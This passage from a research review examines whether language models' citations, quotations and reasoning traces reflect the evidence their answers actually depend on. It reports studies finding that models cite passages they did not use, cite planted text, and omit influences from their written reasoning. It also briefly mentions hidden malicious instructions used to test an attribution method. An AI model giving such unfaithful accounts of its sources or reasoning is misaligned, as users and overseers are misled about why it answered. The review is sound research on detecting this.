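correctness ratio = (correctness when the model cites) ÷ (correctness when it only answers) × 100%

A ratio below 100% means answers got worse. Yeginbergen and colleagues report FullCite's results with and without citations, which allows a similar calculation. On BioASQ, answers to all four question types scored higher with citations. But on the yes/no questions in ExpertQA, macro-F1 fell from 49.0% without citations to 38.5% with constrained decoding, a ratio of about 79%. The extra refusals under constrained decoding may be one reason.

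Training a model to cite can also make its answers less correct. *C²-Cite* (2026) reports this effect in a model fine-tuned on examples with citations, compared with one fine-tuned on the same examples without them. The paper suggests that citation markers disrupt the writing patterns a model learned earlier.

If quotations replace the source, they may leave out something the answer needs. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) measured the effect of selecting passages, which carries the same risk. Models had to find an article's hypotheses and the statistical evidence for them, using either the full text or retrieved passages. Using five passages instead of the full text raised the average F1 for hypotheses from 0.39 to 0.43 but lowered the F1 for evidence from 0.24 to 0.20. With twenty passages, the F1 for evidence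 recovered to 0.25, so the smaller selection had left out useful material.

### Rival explanations for a gain

When quoting helps, it may do so for at least four reasons: the model searches the source more carefully, has a second copy of the evidence close to the answer, does more computation, or attends less to distracting text.

Better search cannot be the whole explanation. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) added irrelevant text to multiple-choice problems until they were 30,000 tokens long. Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the evidence and question perfectly for 970 of 1,000 problems, yet its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Accuracy also fell when the filler was only blank space and when the model could not attend to the filler at all, so the length of the input did harm even without distraction.

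Du and colleagues then had GPT-4o recite the evidence before answering from a new, shorter prompt, which improved its results on a long-document benchmark by up to 4%. Quoting within a single response can't help by shortening the context, because the document remains and the quotation adds more text.

The evidence that repetition helps is stronger. A model processes text in order, so when a document comes before the question, the model processes it without the question as context. A second copy of the document, placed after the question, can be processed with that context. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models the whole prompt twice in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. Accuracy improved significantly in 47 of 70 tests and never fell significantly. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list rose from 21.3% to 97.3%. Adding periods to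 make the prompt equally long did not help, so length alone does not explain the gains. But *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found no effect from repeating only the question.

Repeating the prompt made little difference when the models reasoned step by step, with 5 improvements, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues expected this because models often begin their reasoning by restating parts of the prompt. Telling a model to quote may likewise add little if it already copies passages into its reasoning.

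The effect of extra computation is harder to separate, because a model may start solving the problem while it extracts. To prevent this, *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (2025) uses an extraction prompt that forbids solving anything or doing calculations. A stricter comparison would have the other system write the same amount of text without quoting the evidence.

*Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much seven reasoning models copied from long arithmetic problems that contained distracting text. All seven copied more as the problems got longer. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 55% to 64% of the problems correctly when under 40% of the ten-token sequences in its reasoning came from the prompt. Above that level, its accuracy dropped to 11% and then to zero as copying increased. When it answered correctly, it copied more of the key evidence and less of the irrelevant text.

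This pattern held among problems that needed similar numbers of steps, but it is still a correlation. Copying irrelevant text may have caused the errors, or models may have copied more of it when they were already failing to solve the problem. Either way, the benefit of quoting seems to depend on choosing relevant passages.

### Why higher accuracy does not show faithfulness

None of these explanations requires the answer to depend on the quotation shown. In the trial example, copying the sentence about 240 adults and 60 dropouts might improve accuracy by helping the model recognize the trial and recall the published figure of 180. With Claude 2.1, much of the gain may have come from making the model willing to answer.

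A higher average score also doesn't show whether the model relied on its quotations for most questions. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without quoting, and those same 80 plus another 10 when it quotes first. Even if the quotations produced all 10 extra answers, the other 80 could still come from memory. Accuracy can even rise while dependence on evidence falls. Further training made Qwen3-4B more accurate on scientific papers but more likely to keep its answer after the evidence changed.

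Citation quality can also improve while answers stay almost the same. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) varied how much text each citation covered. Moving from the smallest citations to the best-performing size improved a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's citation score by 25.5%, but changed answer correctness by only 0.8%.

A model given only quotations may still need information they don't contain. For example, one LLMQuoter question is whether *Finding Dory* or *The Wild Country* was created first. The reference quotations date *The Wild Country* to 1970 and *Finding Nemo* to 2003, but give no date for *Finding Dory*. A model can choose *The Wild Country* for the right reason only if it learned in training that *Finding Dory* came after *Finding Nemo*.

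## Do models cite the passages they used?

Models do not reliably cite the passages that shaped their answers. When researchers copy a few words of an answer into another passage, the model sometimes cites that passage instead. Removing passages from the context shows that answers sometimes depend on passages the model never cited. Most of these experiments used small models or models from 2024, so the rates may differ for the strongest current models.

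### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues built the planting test on the idea that irrelevant text should not change a citation while the answer stays the same. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites passages for particular phrases in its answer.
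2. Software takes one cited phrase, typically about four tokens long, and adds it to a passage that the model did not cite for that phrase.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its context.
4. If the phrase appears in the new answer, the researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for it.

In one example, researchers asked Command R+ who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. It named Carl Weathers and cited two passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer but cited the Nixon text as well as the two original passages.

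The results depended heavily on where the researchers planted the phrase:

| Altered passage | Tests | Phrase appeared again | Model cited the altered passage | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant, according to the model, but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

Each rate is a share of the tests in which the phrase appeared again. Out of all tests, the rates would be 9%, 39% and 35%.

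A moved citation could be legitimate if the altered passage now contained the whole claim. The published version of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) reports a further run to check this, in which the model received only the altered passage. It produced the original phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when it received passages it had originally cited. Most of the altered passages therefore seem not to have contained the claim. But the rate for the original passages was also low, and a model that had relied on them should have recovered its answer more often. The researchers suggest that unstable generation and unfaithful original citations may both contribute.

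### A reproduction with a control

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on four collections of questions. They required the model to end every sentence with exactly one citation. Their software took the four consecutive words with the most characters from a sentence in the answer and added them to another passage. After the model answered again, the software found the new sentence that best matched the original and checked its citation.

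When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still in its context.

A model might have cited the altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract a control:

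attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

In their main condition, the words go into a retrieved passage that the answer did not cite. Taking them out again restores the original context exactly. The model always picks the most probable token, so it would repeat its first answer, which did not cite that passage. The control is therefore zero, and the attributable rate equals the raw rate:

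| Collection | Citations that moved | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4% to 17.8% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2% to 12.0% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8% to 18.2% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8% to 3.9% |

The passages for the first three collections come from Wikipedia. RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, but the researchers could not tell which difference explains its lower rate.

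The control matters most when the model already cites the altered passage for something else. Suppose an answer about the trial has two sentences, one citing passage A and the other citing passage B. The researchers add words from the first sentence to passage B and check whether the new answer cites B anywhere. It probably will, because the original answer already cited B.

On NQ, the new answer cited the altered passage somewhere in 58 of 69 cases, or 84.1%. With nothing planted, the model cited the passage in all 69 cases, so the attributable rate is 84.1 − 100 = −15.9 percentage points. Without this control, the 84.1% would look like severe post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the sentence that supplied the words, the control rate fell to zero and the planted rate to 9 of 69, or 13.0%.

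This mistake does not directly explain the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found in the same condition. They ran no control, but they counted only citations for the selected phrase, not citations anywhere in the answer. The missing control probably made little difference for random passages. Khan and Bhuyan had to measure that control because the test swaps in a passage from a different question, and their models cited that passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases when it was unaltered.

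### Why the two studies' rates are not comparable

The highest rate was 57% for Command R+ and 14.8% for Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers altered an uncited passage. The two tests differ in several ways, so these rates do not show that the smaller model cites more faithfully.

Command R+ cited about three passages per phrase on average, so it could add the altered passage and keep the others, as it did with Carl Weathers. Qwen2.5-7B could give only one citation per sentence, so it had to drop the original to cite the altered passage. The planted text also differed, because Command R+ marked the phrases it cited, which were often complete names, while the text for Qwen2.5-7B was selected by character count and could be a fragment such as "Heath Ledger plays the".

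The studies also calculated their rates from different totals. Wallat and colleagues excluded cases in which the phrase did not reappear. Khan and Bhuyan kept every case because the chosen words appeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nothing had been planted, so their appearance is weak evidence that the planting had any effect.

### Training on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Other researchers had trained all three from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding final answers that matched a reference. Nothing in those rewards depended on whether the agent cited the passage it had used. With the same five passages for every model, these percentages of citations moved to the altered passage:

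| Collection | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents did detectably better than the original model. R-Search had a higher rate on all four collections, but only the 3-point increase on RAGTruth was statistically significant. That result was weaker with other methods of planting and counting.

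The design had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. On NQ, the 95% confidence interval for Search-R1 ran from 6.9 points below the original model to 4.2 points above it, so training could have halved the rate. On RAGTruth, the original rate was only 2.9%, so a 7-point improvement was impossible.

The agents had also learned to run their own searches, but here they had to answer from fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the comparison covers somewhat different questions for each model. It also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other training on search tasks.

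### What a moved citation shows

When the model cited the passage about the cartoon for the Joker question instead, its answer stayed the same. It may have taken Ledger's name from the passage about him both times, or from its training both times. A changed citation shows that wording affects which passage the model cites, but it doesn't show where the answer came from.

Khan and Bhuyan also suggest a more charitable explanation, that the model may have been following instructions. The prompt told it to answer from the numbered passages, and after planting, the altered passage did contain some of the answer's words. The researchers did not check a sample of cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits. They always planted the words at the end of a passage, so position may also have contributed.

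A citation can also stay put without being faithful. If a model remembers the answer 180 and cites the sentence about dropouts, planting "remained at week 12" in a passage about earlier trials might not move the citation, because the original sentence supports the answer much better. The model would then pass the test even though it answered from memory. The share of citations that are unfaithful could therefore be higher or lower than the share that move.

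### Citing and answering inside a model

Van Dort and Heuss, who linked citations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to matching names, ran each question twice, once with a document that answered it, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a similar sentence about something else. Then they used activation patching, which copies some of the model's internal values from one run into the other. They measured how strongly the model preferred to open a citation rather than end the sentence:

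score = (preference after copying − preference with the irrelevant document) ÷ (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

Copying the values from the run with the relevant document scores 1 if it fully restores the citation and 0 if it has no effect.

The question "What is the capital of Uganda?" was identical in both runs, yet copying the internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. The model seems to have marked the name as one that also appeared in the document. The values at the answer were not among the strongest influences, although they should have been if the citation depended on how the model reached its answer.

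The researchers could also change the citations without changing most answers. They restored over 90% of missing citations by making the components that promote citing 20% stronger, which had a negligible effect on whether the answers were correct. They removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations by weakening the components that citing depends on, which slightly reduced accuracy.

That fits their view that citing can be a separate process from answering. The evidence for name matching is weaker. The relevant and irrelevant documents differed mainly in topic, so comparing them was bound to highlight names. A document about Uganda that did not mention its capital would have been a better test.

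### Removing the evidence

Removal tests ask whether the answer depends on the evidence. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for excerpts that a model gives as reasons for a prediction. Applied to a quoted answer, with the question always in the prompt, they are:

comprehensiveness = P(answer | everything) − P(answer | everything except the evidence)

sufficiency = P(answer | everything) − P(answer | evidence alone)

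A high comprehensiveness score means that the model becomes much less confident without the evidence. For sufficiency, a lower score is better, and a score near zero means that the evidence alone supports the answer about as well as the full context does.

Suppose a model gives the answer 180 a probability of 0.90 with the full trial report, 0.85 without the sentence about dropouts, and 0.88 with that sentence alone. Then

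comprehensiveness = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05

sufficiency = 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02

The sentence is nearly enough by itself to produce the answer, yet removing it hardly affects the answer. This may be because the information appears elsewhere in the report. If a table also gives 180, the model can use the table when the sentence is missing. The model may also remember the figure from training, in which case it needs neither the sentence nor the table.

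Running the model again without documents helps to separate these explanations. If the model still gives 180 a probability of 0.84, memory accounts for most of its confidence, and the good sufficiency score is weak evidence about the sentence. If the probability falls to 0.05, the answer must come from the report, and the model probably found it in a second place there. Even then, the test shows only that the sentence can produce the answer by itself, not whether the model used the sentence or the table when it had both.

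Removing any text can disturb a model, so DeYoung and colleagues compared their results with random removal. One method they tested, LIME, estimates the influence of words by altering the input many times. On film reviews, removing the words LIME selected lowered the model's confidence by an average of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random words. A negative score means that the model became more confident without the words that supposedly supported its prediction.

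They also found that the words people consider important may not be the ones that matter to the model. Attention weights, which indicate how heavily a model draws on each word, agreed best with evidence marked by people on five of seven datasets. But on all seven, removing the words selected by LIME reduced the model's confidence more than removing those selected by attention. This is a reason not to judge evidence by how convincing it looks, but the models were small text classifiers, so the results can't be used as estimates for current models.

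### Estimating the influence of each sentence

Removing one sentence at a time is slow with a long document and can miss sentences that repeat each other. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the influence of all the sentences together:

1. Software splits the context into sentences.
2. It makes 32 or more versions of the context, leaving out each sentence with a probability of one half.
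3. For each version, it computes the probability that the model would write the original statement.
4. It fits a simple formula that predicts this probability from which sentences are present.

If p is the probability of the statement, the formula is

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Each vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight wᵢ is that sentence's influence score, and b is a constant. On this scale, the fall from 0.90 to 0.85 in the trial example is a drop from about 2.20 to 1.73, or 0.46 when calculated before rounding.

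The fitting method, called LASSO, sets most weights to zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, which is also why 32 versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences about Antarctica. To test ContextCite on cases with a known cause, the researchers hid malicious instructions in documents. When the instructions changed the response, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential text more than 95% of the time.

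The formula still handles redundancy poorly. It adds up each sentence's separate effect, so it can't properly represent a case in which either of two sentences is enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect it to fail when many sentences contain the same information, because the response would change only if all of them were missing.

Good evidence can also score low when the model learned the answer in training. Given an article about the Australian politician Robert Askin, Llama 3 8B correctly named his party as the Liberals. The highest-scoring sentence in the article scored only 0.039, compared with 34.3 for the top source in a summary of a news story. The model may have learned Askin's party in training, or so many sentences may have indicated it that removing half of them made no difference.

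ContextCite can also miss a source's influence when the response has already repeated the information, which is especially important for extract-then-answer. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite scores the second sentence with the first still in place, so removing the source of the birth year may have no visible effect on the age. Similarly, if a response about the trial begins by quoting the sentence about dropouts, the quotation remains when ContextCite removes the original. The original could then get a low score for the answer 180, even though the answer depends on it through the quotation. Testing for that dependence requires changing the quotation as well.

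### Removing, replacing and duplicating passages

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, altered one passage at a time in three ways. They removed it, replaced it with a related passage that did not support the answer, or added a second copy. The models received five passages and had to list the ones they had relied on. Where possible, the researchers altered a listed passage that was also known to support the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

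| Questions and model | Unchanged | Removed | Replaced | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 28.5 | 27.0 | 58.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen3-8B | 54.0 | 39.0 | 37.0 | 51.0 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-5.2 | 69.0 | 48.0 | 49.0 | 67.0 |

In a separate run on HotpotQA without any passages, Qwen3-8B answered 22% of questions correctly. Losing one passage therefore eliminated most of the benefit the model got from the passages. GPT-5.2 lost less, perhaps because it had memorized more or used the remaining passages better.

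Many answers clearly depended on the altered passages. But Jain and Vedam did not run the same tests on passages the models had left off their lists, so their results show that useful evidence matters, not that a model's list identifies the passages that mattered most. They describe their measurements as sensitivity to changes in the prompt rather than strong evidence of causation, because removing a passage also shortens the prompt and changes how the model distributes its attention.

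They also measured redundancy directly, using 51 questions for which the search had found at least two supporting passages. They scored each answer by its word overlap (F1) with the reference answer. Removing one supporting passage lowered the average score by 0.205 and removing the other lowered it by 0.186, but removing both lowered it by 0.493. In 13.7% of cases, removing either passage alone did no harm but removing both made the answer fail, so a test that removed one passage at a time would have wrongly suggested that the model needed neither.

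Adding a second copy barely changed accuracy but changed which passages the models cited as used. The shift was larger when the copy came at the front than at the end. Some of the shift may only reflect a model citing one copy instead of the other. Still, the passages a model cites can change even when its context gains no new information.

### Comparing cited passages with influential ones

A direct test of citations compares the effect of removing cited passages with the effect of removing uncited ones. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited exactly the two documents that human annotators had marked as evidence. But removing one of these documents had only a weak effect, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer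 or the citations. Passages about other American filmmakers may also have influenced the model. This is a single example, and a change in the citations alone would not show that a document had affected the answer.

*OmniTrace* (2026) tests this across many responses from models that can process documents, audio and video. The models had to cite part of their input after each sentence. The researchers then hid the cited parts and, separately, the same number of parts chosen by their own attribution method. For Qwen2.5-Omni, hiding the method's choices had 1.7 times as much effect as hiding the cited parts when the input was a document, and 3.1 times as much when it was audio. For video, the two had about the same effect.

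Of the 120 audio responses that cited a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions, so some citations were clearly not based on the input. The results varied between models. With MiniCPM-o 4.5, for audio, the parts the method selected mattered more than the parts the model cited, but the cited parts mattered more for video and quotations.

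## Does the answer change when the extracted evidence changes?

The most direct way to test whether an answer depends on a quotation is to change the quotation and see whether the answer changes. Researchers don't seem to have done this yet with quotations the model extracted itself. They have done it with reasoning traces, and small and mid-sized models usually gave the conclusion written in the trace, even when the source contradicted it. Altered quotations might have a similar effect, but unlike most reasoning traces, quotations often don't contain a conclusion.

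### Changing the quotation and the source separately

Suppose a model has copied "60 dropped out before week 12" from the trial report and is about to answer. A researcher could stop it there, change the 60 in the quotation to 90, leave the report alone and let the model continue. The researcher could also do the reverse, changing the report to 90 while the quotation still says 60. The table shows what the model would answer if it relied entirely on the report, the quotation or its memory:

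| Dropouts in the report | Dropouts in the quotation | Answer from the report | Answer from the quotation | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 60 | 90 | 180 | 150 | 180 |
| 90 | 60 | 150 | 180 | 180 |
| 90 | 90 | 150 | 150 | 180 |

Neither edit is enough alone. If only the quotation changes and the model still answers 180, it could be using the report or its memory. If only the report changes, an answer of 180 could come from the quotation or from memory. A model that answers 150 after the first edit and 180 after the second is following its quotation. If it answers 180 after each edit alone but 150 when both texts say 90, it does use the context, but it may rely on memory when the two copies disagree.

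Models also make mistakes when nobody has edited anything, so the effect of the quotation is a difference:

effect = P(150 | report 60, quotation 90) − P(150 | report 60, quotation 60)

A small effect would not always be a bad sign, because a careful model that normally answers from its quotations might still go back to the report when a quotation doesn't match it.

Most experiments with documents change only the source and have the model start again, so any quotation it writes can change too, as in the last row of the table. Xu and colleagues edited facts in scientific papers and also checked that editing alone did little harm. Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 48.7% when they reworded the evidence without changing its meaning, compared with 49.0% without the rewording. When they deleted the evidence, the model correctly declined to answer in only 22.0% of cases. Jain and Vedam also altered only the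 source. Such experiments show how much answers depend on the source, but not whether the source affects the answer through a quotation.

### Earlier tests of written reasoning

Work on chain-of-thought faithfulness began with influences that models didn't mention. According to Xu and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's written reasoning could leave out features of the prompt that had biased its answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer, similarly failed to mention hints that had influenced them.

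Lanham and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning itself. According to Garcia's summary of their results in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), cutting the reasoning short or corrupting its steps could lower accuracy, which suggests that at least some of the reasoning affected the answer. Reasoning can pass this kind of test and still omit other influences on the answer.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers keep the question fixed, insert a hint at the start of the model's trace, and check whether the answer omits something the model would normally include. They then ask the model about the change. As the title indicates, the inserted text affected answers and the models did not acknowledge it.

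How much an answer depends on the trace also seems to vary from question to question. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) tested this by replacing a model's internal values at the words of the trace. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, some correct answers depended strongly on the trace and others not at all. In some of the strongly dependent cases, the model had started with little confidence in the answer, which is consistent with it using written reasoning mainly when it has no ready answer.

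### Setting a trace against the evidence

In October 2026, Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, ran an experiment close to the one in the table, with a reasoning trace in place of the quotation. They used HotpotQA and MuSiQue, a similar collection, and prepared each case in four steps:

1. Gemma 3 27B proposes a different answer of the same type, such as another city. Software puts it in place of the original answer throughout the supporting paragraphs. This gives the original evidence, E₀, and an edited version, E₁.
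2. Gemma 3 27B answers the question from each version. The researchers keep the pair only if both answers match the evidence, which left 683 pairs from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue.
3. The model under test writes a trace from each version, r₀ and r₁. The researchers keep the pair only if each trace contains its own answer and not the other one.
4. The model answers with all four combinations of evidence and trace.

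The trace is stale when the model has E₀ with r₁, or E₁ with r₀, because its conclusion comes from evidence that has since changed. In one case, the edited evidence gave a different birthplace for the television host Jimmy Fallon. Gemma4-E4B wrote a trace from that version and then had to answer with the original evidence in its context.

The model gave its final answer in one of two ways. In continuation, the prompt contained the question and the current evidence, software placed the stored trace in the model's own thinking, and the model wrote a short answer straight after it. In a separate call, the model received a new request containing the question, the trace and then the evidence, with thinking turned off. Neither method let the model reason further.

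The study tested eight models, and three of them answered in both ways. The table shows how often their answers matched only the current evidence or only the stale trace. The remaining answers matched neither or both.

| Questions and model | Continuation: evidence | Continuation: trace | Separate call: evidence | Separate call: trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 15.9% |
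| HotpotQA, Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 77.6% | 74.2% | 19.8% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 72.2% | 60.1% | 34.0% |
| MuSiQue, gpt-oss-20b | 11.8% | 82.6% | 62.1% | 31.1% |
| MuSiQue, Gemma4-E4B | 9.5% | 75.8% | 59.5% | 27.7% |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B | 10.7% | 79.8% | 40.7% | 52.3% |

Memory can't explain most of the trace-following. With E₀ and r₁, the stale answer is one that Gemma 3 27B made up for the experiment. It doesn't appear in the current evidence, and the tested models are unlikely to have learned it in training. The six models that answered by continuation still gave it in 60.1% to 84.7% of cases, so it almost certainly came from the trace.

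Memory did seem to strengthen the effect. In nearly every comparison, models followed a stale trace more often when it contained the original answer than when it contained an invented one. The difference was greatest for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest model, which the researchers tested only with separate calls and on 149 pairs. It followed 16.1% of traces containing the invented answer and 54.4% of those containing the original. Some edited passages may still have hinted at the original answer, so memory may not account for all of the difference.

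A removal test would have missed the difference between the two ways of answering. When the trace and the evidence agreed, removing the trace lowered gpt-oss-20b's HotpotQA score by 4.7 percentage points with either way of answering. Measures such as comprehensiveness can therefore show that a model benefits from a piece of text, but not whether that text would override the source.

### The order of the inputs

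The separate call puts the evidence immediately before the answer, where continuation has the trace. Li and colleagues tested the effect of this order by repeating the separate call with the evidence first and the trace last. On HotpotQA, Gemma4-E4B's rate of following the evidence fell from 74.2% to 37.8%, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 60.1% to 28.8%. Across both datasets, the order accounted for 60% to 91% of the gap between the separate call and continuation for these models.

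For gpt-oss-20b, the rate on HotpotQA fell only from 78.0% to 70.8%, so most of its gap must come from placing the trace in the model's thinking or from the different instructions. When the trace was labelled as the model's own earlier work, all three models followed the evidence slightly more often, by 3 to 8 points, so the label didn't make them rely more on the trace.

Telling the model to check its trace did not help either. Qwen3-14B followed the evidence in 12.9% of HotpotQA conflicts when told to compare each step with the evidence and follow the evidence if they disagreed, compared with 14.1% without that instruction. The rate rose to 86.6% when the model could reason again from the current evidence, with the old trace supplied as notes that might be wrong, but this roughly doubled the amount of text it had to write.

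A quote-first response is ordered much like continuation, with the source first, then text the model has written, then the answer. If quotations affect answers the way traces do, the model would often use a misquoted number instead of the correct one in the source, and telling it to double-check might not prevent this.

However, models do not always rely on what they wrote earlier. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) tested how models revise an answer after some of its support is withdrawn. On one task, when the right answer stayed the same, accuracy was 12.3 points lower with access to the initial evidence blocked, and 0.9 points higher with access to the model's earlier answer blocked instead. The compared runs had separate conversation histories, so the blocking may not be the only cause of the difference.

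### Swapping an answer and deleting a step

Li and colleagues also edited the traces of four Qwen3 models on questions they had answered correctly. The models answered by continuation, with all the original evidence still in the context. One edit replaced the correct answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. The other deleted the step most similar to one of the supporting sentences, which is the part of a trace that most resembles a quotation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that became wrong:

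| Model | HotpotQA, answer swapped | HotpotQA, step deleted | MuSiQue, answer swapped | MuSiQue, step deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 51.1 | 11.1 | 63.5 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.7 | 5.4 | 63.6 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7 | 5.5 | 60.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9 | 5.4 | 46.9 | 7.7 |

Rewording the trace broke only about 1% to 5% of answers, so the swap broke answers mostly because it changed the content. The model gave the inserted title as its answer in 27.5% to 41.8% of the swapped cases.

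Deleting evidence from a trace is not equivalent to changing its conclusion, so a model whose answer changes only after the second edit may still use the evidence. Suppose a trace reads "The trial enrolled 240 adults. 60 dropped out. So 180 remained." If a researcher deletes the middle sentence, the 60 is still in the source report and the 180 is still in the trace. The model can give the right answer from either one, even if it needed the deleted sentence to work out the 180. Changing 180 to 150 instead adds false information to the trace.

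Models can often answer about as accurately from the conclusion of a trace as from the whole trace. When Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B received the evidence and only the final line of their traces, their accuracy stayed within 2 points of their accuracy with the full trace. Deleting an earlier step therefore tests whether the model still needs that step once it has a conclusion. To test whether the step helped to produce the conclusion, a researcher has to change the step and let the model rewrite everything after it, including the conclusion.

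Timing made a similar difference when the researchers improved the evidence. Qwen3-8B answered 35.0% of the MuSiQue questions correctly when it had both supporting and irrelevant paragraphs throughout. Removing the irrelevant paragraphs raised accuracy to 39.5% when done after the model had written its trace, and to 47.0% when done before.

### Supporting sentences in place of a trace

One of the study's comparisons comes closer to extract-then-answer. The researchers took away the trace and put sentences from the supporting paragraphs in its place, cut to the same length. They compared this with several other texts, always with the full evidence in the context. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference:

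| Text in place of the trace | HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-4B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own trace | 48.0 | 53.1 | 29.9 | 35.9 |
| Final line of the trace | 46.0 | 52.2 | 30.0 | 34.7 |
| Trace without its final line | 42.1 | 50.2 | 21.4 | 32.2 |
| Supporting sentences | 47.5 | 51.6 | 32.6 | 38.1 |
| Placeholder only | 41.8 | 43.7 | 18.2 | 25.6 |
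| Trace from another question | 7.2 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The supporting sentences worked about as well as the trace on HotpotQA and slightly better on MuSiQue. A model therefore doesn't need written reasoning on these questions if it has the right sentences just before it answers.

The researchers selected those sentences using the datasets' annotations, which a real system would not have. For MuSiQue, they found the sentences using the annotated answers to each part of the question, so the selection favored sentences containing the final answer. A model choosing its own quotations would sometimes pick worse ones.

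The comparison also doesn't show that the answers came from the selected sentences. The same sentences were still in the full evidence, and nobody altered either copy. The selected copy may have helped by pointing the model to the right place in the source.

Text in this position can strongly affect an answer. Qwen3-4B got 41.8% of the HotpotQA questions right with the placeholder and 7.2% with a trace from another question, although the evidence it needed was in its context both times.

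### How a stated answer distorts the test

Many tests of written reasoning corrupt one part of it and measure how far accuracy falls. Garcia argues that these tests often detect where the answer appears, not where the reasoning happens. The worked solutions used with GSM8K usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B these solutions and corrupted the last third of each, accuracy fell from 97% to 21%. Corrupting the first or middle third did not lower accuracy.

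A researcher using Lanham and colleagues' method would conclude from this that the last steps matter most. Garcia then removed only the answer line and reran the test. Corrupting the last third now lowered accuracy from 96% to 92%, and corrupting the middle third lowered it slightly more. Garcia used different models and data from Lanham and colleagues, so this does not overturn their results, but it shows that their method can mislead.

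Another experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Correct | 95 | 98.7 |
| Correct | Wrong | 40 | 35.3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 4.7 |

A correct answer line almost entirely made up for bad reasoning, while correct reasoning gave only partial protection against a wrong answer line.

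The position of the wrong answer also mattered here. Qwen 2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the solution. When Garcia moved it to a header before the question, the model repeated it only 2% of the time and got 94% of the problems right.

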